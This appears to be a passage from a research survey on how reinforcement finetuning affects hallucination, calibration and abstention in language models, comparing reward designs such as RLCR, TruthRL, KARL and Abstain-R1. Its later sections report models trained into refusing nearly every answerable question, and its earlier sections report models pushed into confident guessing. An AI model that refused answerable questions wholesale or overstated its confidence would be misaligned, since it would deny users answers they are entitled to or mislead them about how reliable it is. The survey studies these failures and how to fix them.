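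The three models with only reinforcement finetuning allow a cleaner comparison, because each is compared with the base model it was trained from. They lose a lot of accuracy on TriviaQA, but that is not necessarily a hallucination tax either. Yao and colleagues observed that these models tended to repeat one flawed line of thought, or to give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. Those faults would lower a model's accuracy even if it were no more willing to guess than before. The study is good evidence that the order and combination of training stages matter for factual recall, but it does not address whether models abstain when they should.

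### What the 2026 models show

For current commercial models, the most useful measurements come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives each model a net score: the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with no penalty for declining. It also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as

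wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Because the denominator leaves out every question that the model got right, the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, like the last column of the table for o3 and o1. It is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 32% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%, which is about three times the share of its answers that were false.

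The rate can also rise when a model improves and gives no additional false answers. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. If it then answers ten of the declined questions correctly, the rate becomes 20 ÷ 30, or 67%.

Something similar happened with Fable 5.1. On the benchmark's earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5, and linked the increase to a greater tendency to answer. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The nine-point increase in the hallucination rate therefore amounted to fewer than two extra wrong answers per hundred questions. Right answers increased by the same amount, so the net score did not change.

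Even with these qualifications, the differences between models are very large. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54. These two numbers imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Argon's net score isn't among the top three, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. Its hallucination rate is low because it often withheld answers, some of which may have been correct.

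Successive models from one developer can differ almost as much. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November 2025. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a rate 38 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon's rate, measured within a year of the first, was 4%, though on a revised set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy was four points higher than Sol's, so the drop did not come, on balance, from declining questions that Sol would have got right.

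All of these models reason before they answer, and their developers very probably used reinforcement learning to train them. The rates of 4% and 11% show that such training does not inevitably produce a model that answers everything. The choice of data, reward or later training must be able to outweigh any tendency to guess that the reasoning stage creates. Song and colleagues reached the same result on a small scale by changing a tenth of their training problems.

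These models may all still be under the same pressure from reinforcement finetuning, despite the spread in their results. Sol's 92% is about what one would expect from a model trained with a binary correctness reward, and Google may have reached 4% by working hard to counteract that pressure. The developers' own documents don't settle the question. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy point out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. To measure what reinforcement finetuning does to one of these models, researchers would need to test copies from immediately before and after that stage on questions with no answer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with Tülu 3.

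## Does reinforcement learning erode calibration, and can a different reward prevent it?

OpenAI's 2023 technical report showed that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam before post-training, but much less closely after post-training that included reinforcement learning from human feedback. Damani and colleagues ran a similar before-and-after test for RFT with the binary correctness reward. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one passage from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

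Before and after training, the model was asked to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. The last column of the table is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Questions | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before | 39.7% | 0.53 | 93% |
| HotpotQA | After | 63.0% | 0.37 | 100% |
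| Six other datasets | Before | 53.3% | 0.40 | 93% |
| Six other datasets | After | 53.9% | 0.46 | 100% |

After training, the model's stated confidence seems to have been close to certainty on almost every question. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points and confidence by only about 7, so the gap between them shrank. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so the same rise in confidence widened the gap. ECE can therefore fall just because a model gets better at a task while its confidence stays high. At least as measured by ECE, RFT eroded this model's calibration on the other datasets but not on HotpotQA.

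A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In both settings, it fell from 0.54 for the base model, which is only slightly better than chance, to 0.50 for the trained model, which is chance. After training, the model's stated confidence was no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found the same pattern in three models trained on mathematics. ECE fell by between 0.10 and 0.28 on mathematics. On other subjects, it rose from 0.49 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.34 to 0.48 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.44 to 0.53 for a distilled Llama model. Qwen3-8B and the Llama model also lost four to five points of accuracy on those subjects, which explains part of the rise in their ECE.

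Even within mathematics, models can be more overconfident on harder problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, the collection that Song and colleagues used, and tested it on a difficult 2024 competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

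### Why other studies seem to disagree

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. Each model picked one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for R1 Distill Qwen 32B. The two models' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, so accuracy doesn't explain this difference.

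These comparisons don't isolate RFT, though. DeepSeek made R1 Distill with supervised finetuning, and it was compared with a finished chat model that was already very overconfident, choosing one of the top two confidence levels more than 80% of the time. Yoon and colleagues credit the reasoning itself, because Qwen3 was much better calibrated with reasoning on than off. Ordinary models also improved when examples in the prompt showed them how to explore alternatives and backtrack.

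Reasoning may therefore help a model judge its answers even if the binary correctness reward raises its confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues found that longer reasoning made a model abstain less. That is compatible with better calibration, since a model can estimate more accurately how likely its answers are to be correct and still give all of them.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a different source of overconfidence: GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events, such as whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, which should favour accurate probabilities. Yet Qwen3-4B ended with an ECE of 0.29 under standard GRPO, compared with 0.04 or less under PPO and under GRPO without this division.

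Dividing by the standard deviation pushes the model towards certainty. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model predicts 75% in one attempt and 85% in another. If the event happens, the higher prediction scores better by 0.125. If it doesn't, the higher prediction scores worse by 0.511. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these differences almost cancel, as they should for two predictions equally far from the true probability. After the division, the prediction with the better score always gets +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference was. The higher prediction gets +1 four times out of five, so training favours it.

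This fault lies in the algorithm, and it appeared under a reward that scores confidence. It can't explain overconfidence in models trained with PPO, and PPO's good calibration here doesn't show that PPO would preserve calibration under a reward that ignores confidence.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that scores both the answer and the stated confidence q. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

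reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model claims 0.9, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, or −0.27 on average. If it claims 0.3, it earns 0.51 or −0.09, which averages 0.09. In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns

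p² − (q − p)²

on average. The best q is p itself, and the reward is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both points as a theorem.

The theorem fails for some penalties that favour accurate forecasts. With a logarithmic penalty, the 30% answer would earn about −0.31 even at the right confidence. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty is bounded.

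On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03 with an accuracy of 62.1%, less than a point below ordinary RFT. On the other datasets, accuracy was 56.2% and ECE was 0.21, about half the base model's but still large enough to mislead someone who took the stated confidence literally. AUROC rose to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets, so the model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

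RLCR doesn't always improve AUROC. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's responses had a confidence below 0.5. The model therefore rarely produced low values that could be rewarded, and it mostly shifted between a few high ones. To address this, they add supervised finetuning before RLCR, using examples spread evenly across the confidence range.

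Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also found that stated confidences cluster on a few values, even after training with a calibration reward. They instead measure confidence by the relative probability the model gives to two reserved tokens, which can vary continuously.

### Does calibration have to cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that training a model for accuracy conflicts with training it for calibration. Their proof assumes that the model is overconfident and that its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Under these assumptions, making right answers more probable also makes high-confidence answers more probable, which raises the model's average confidence when it is already too high.

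This is consistent with the theorem behind RLCR. The theorem identifies the responses that earn the most reward, while Ma and colleagues describe the direction of a single update from an overconfident starting point. Two goals can conflict during training and still be compatible when reward is highest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a training run of ordinary length will reach that point.

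The conflict may also be less general than the proof suggests. The proof's calibration gradient accounts for the change in confidence but not the simultaneous change in accuracy. When accuracy rises faster than confidence, as it did on HotpotQA, the gap between them closes.

Lee and Lee found that RLCR scored lower than ordinary RFT on mathematics, by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 for the distilled Llama model. On other subjects, it scored higher than ordinary RFT for Qwen3-8B and the distilled Llama model.

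Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, scores the reasoning and the stated confidence separately and uses each score to train only the corresponding part of the response. The target for confidence combines the correctness of the individual answer with the success rate of the whole group, which is a less noisy measure of the question's difficulty. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched ordinary GRPO in accuracy and outperformed RLCR by 4.3%. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B. Better training therefore seems able to reduce the conflict between accuracy and calibration.

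### Penalising wrong answers

RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. If a model accurately reports its confidence in an answer, its average reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is never below zero, so even an answer that is probably wrong earns at least as much on average as a response with zero reward. Abstaining is worthwhile only if a wrong answer earns less than "I don't know".

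Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ).

With no penalty, the threshold is 0%. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to use this kind of scoring and state the threshold in the instructions. For a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer would be t ÷ (1 − t). They argue for changing the main benchmarks because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. AA-Omniscience's net score already corresponds to a penalty of 1.

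Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a penalty of 1 in the training reward, with GRPO. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The last column covers responses that were neither right nor wrong.

| Documents | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
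| No | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None (prompt only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, TruthRL produced 5.7 fewer right answers and 42.8 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the binary reward. With documents, it produced 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones. TruthRL is therefore better in both settings if a wrong answer is at least a third as bad as a right answer is good.

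### When models learn to abstain from everything

The size of the reward for abstaining can matter a lot. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable r for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the probability p of being right is above (1 + r) ÷ 2.

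| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The threshold explains much of the difference between the models. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer, and Qwen got 67.5%. If a model can't tell which questions it knows, its best policy is to answer every question when its overall accuracy is above the threshold and none when it is below. Granite's abstention jumped just as the threshold passed its accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy stayed slightly above even the highest threshold. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but a jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be noise.

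Even a small reward for refusing can make a search agent refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up answers in Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal 0.05, so answering earned more on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeded 5%. When trained without the reward for refusing, the agent answered 49.3% of questions correctly. With it, the agent refused 99.9% of questions and got none right.

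The way GRPO scales advantages may explain this. If a group contains seven wrong answers worth 0 and one abstention worth r, the average reward is r/8 and the standard deviation is r√7/8. The abstention's advantage is then √7, or about 2.65, whatever the value of r. In any group without a right answer, rewarding abstention with 0.05 therefore encourages it as strongly as rewarding it with 1. An agent that is still learning to search produces many such groups.

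Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". In their experiments, most of the early learning signal about abstention came from groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions. In one setting, TruthRL's reward led Llama to abstain on every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by first finetuning the agent on 5,000 examples of successful searching. A refusal reward of 0.20 then produced a refusal rate of 23.9%. They also tried Song and colleagues' remedy of mixing unanswerable questions into the training data. When these made up 30% of the data, an agent without the preliminary finetuning refused 52.2% of the test questions, all of which had answers, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. An agent with the finetuning refused only 1.8%. The same mixture can therefore lead to far too much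 abstention or almost none, depending on how the model behaves when training begins.

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, varies the reward by question. If any answer in a question's group is right, the model apparently can answer, so wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the binary correctness reward, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain. The second stage uses the new reward for all questions.

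On NaturalQuestions, Llama trained with KARL got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, and abstained on the rest. TruthRL's reward gave 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong. KARL's accuracy was four points higher than the untrained model's, but 13.6 points lower than with the binary reward. Lucky guesses can also pass KARL's test of what a model knows, since a model with a 10% chance of success would get at least one right answer in eight attempts 57% of the time. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore abstention because there were no abstentions to reward.

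In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with supervised finetuning on abstention, then with GRPO on a mixture that included SUM problems. On an unanswerable question, the reward was 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. This addresses a weakness in the original SUM reward, which gave full credit for an abstention with a wrong explanation. On an answerable question, the reward for "I don't know" was −1, lower than the 0 for a wrong answer.

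| Model | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for over-abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Abstain-R1 was more accurate than the original model, which Liang and colleagues present as evidence that it preserves performance on answerable questions. It was 10.3 points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable data, and it abstained on about a fifth of the answerable questions. But it abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 4.4%, and correctly explained what was wrong with 55.1% of them.
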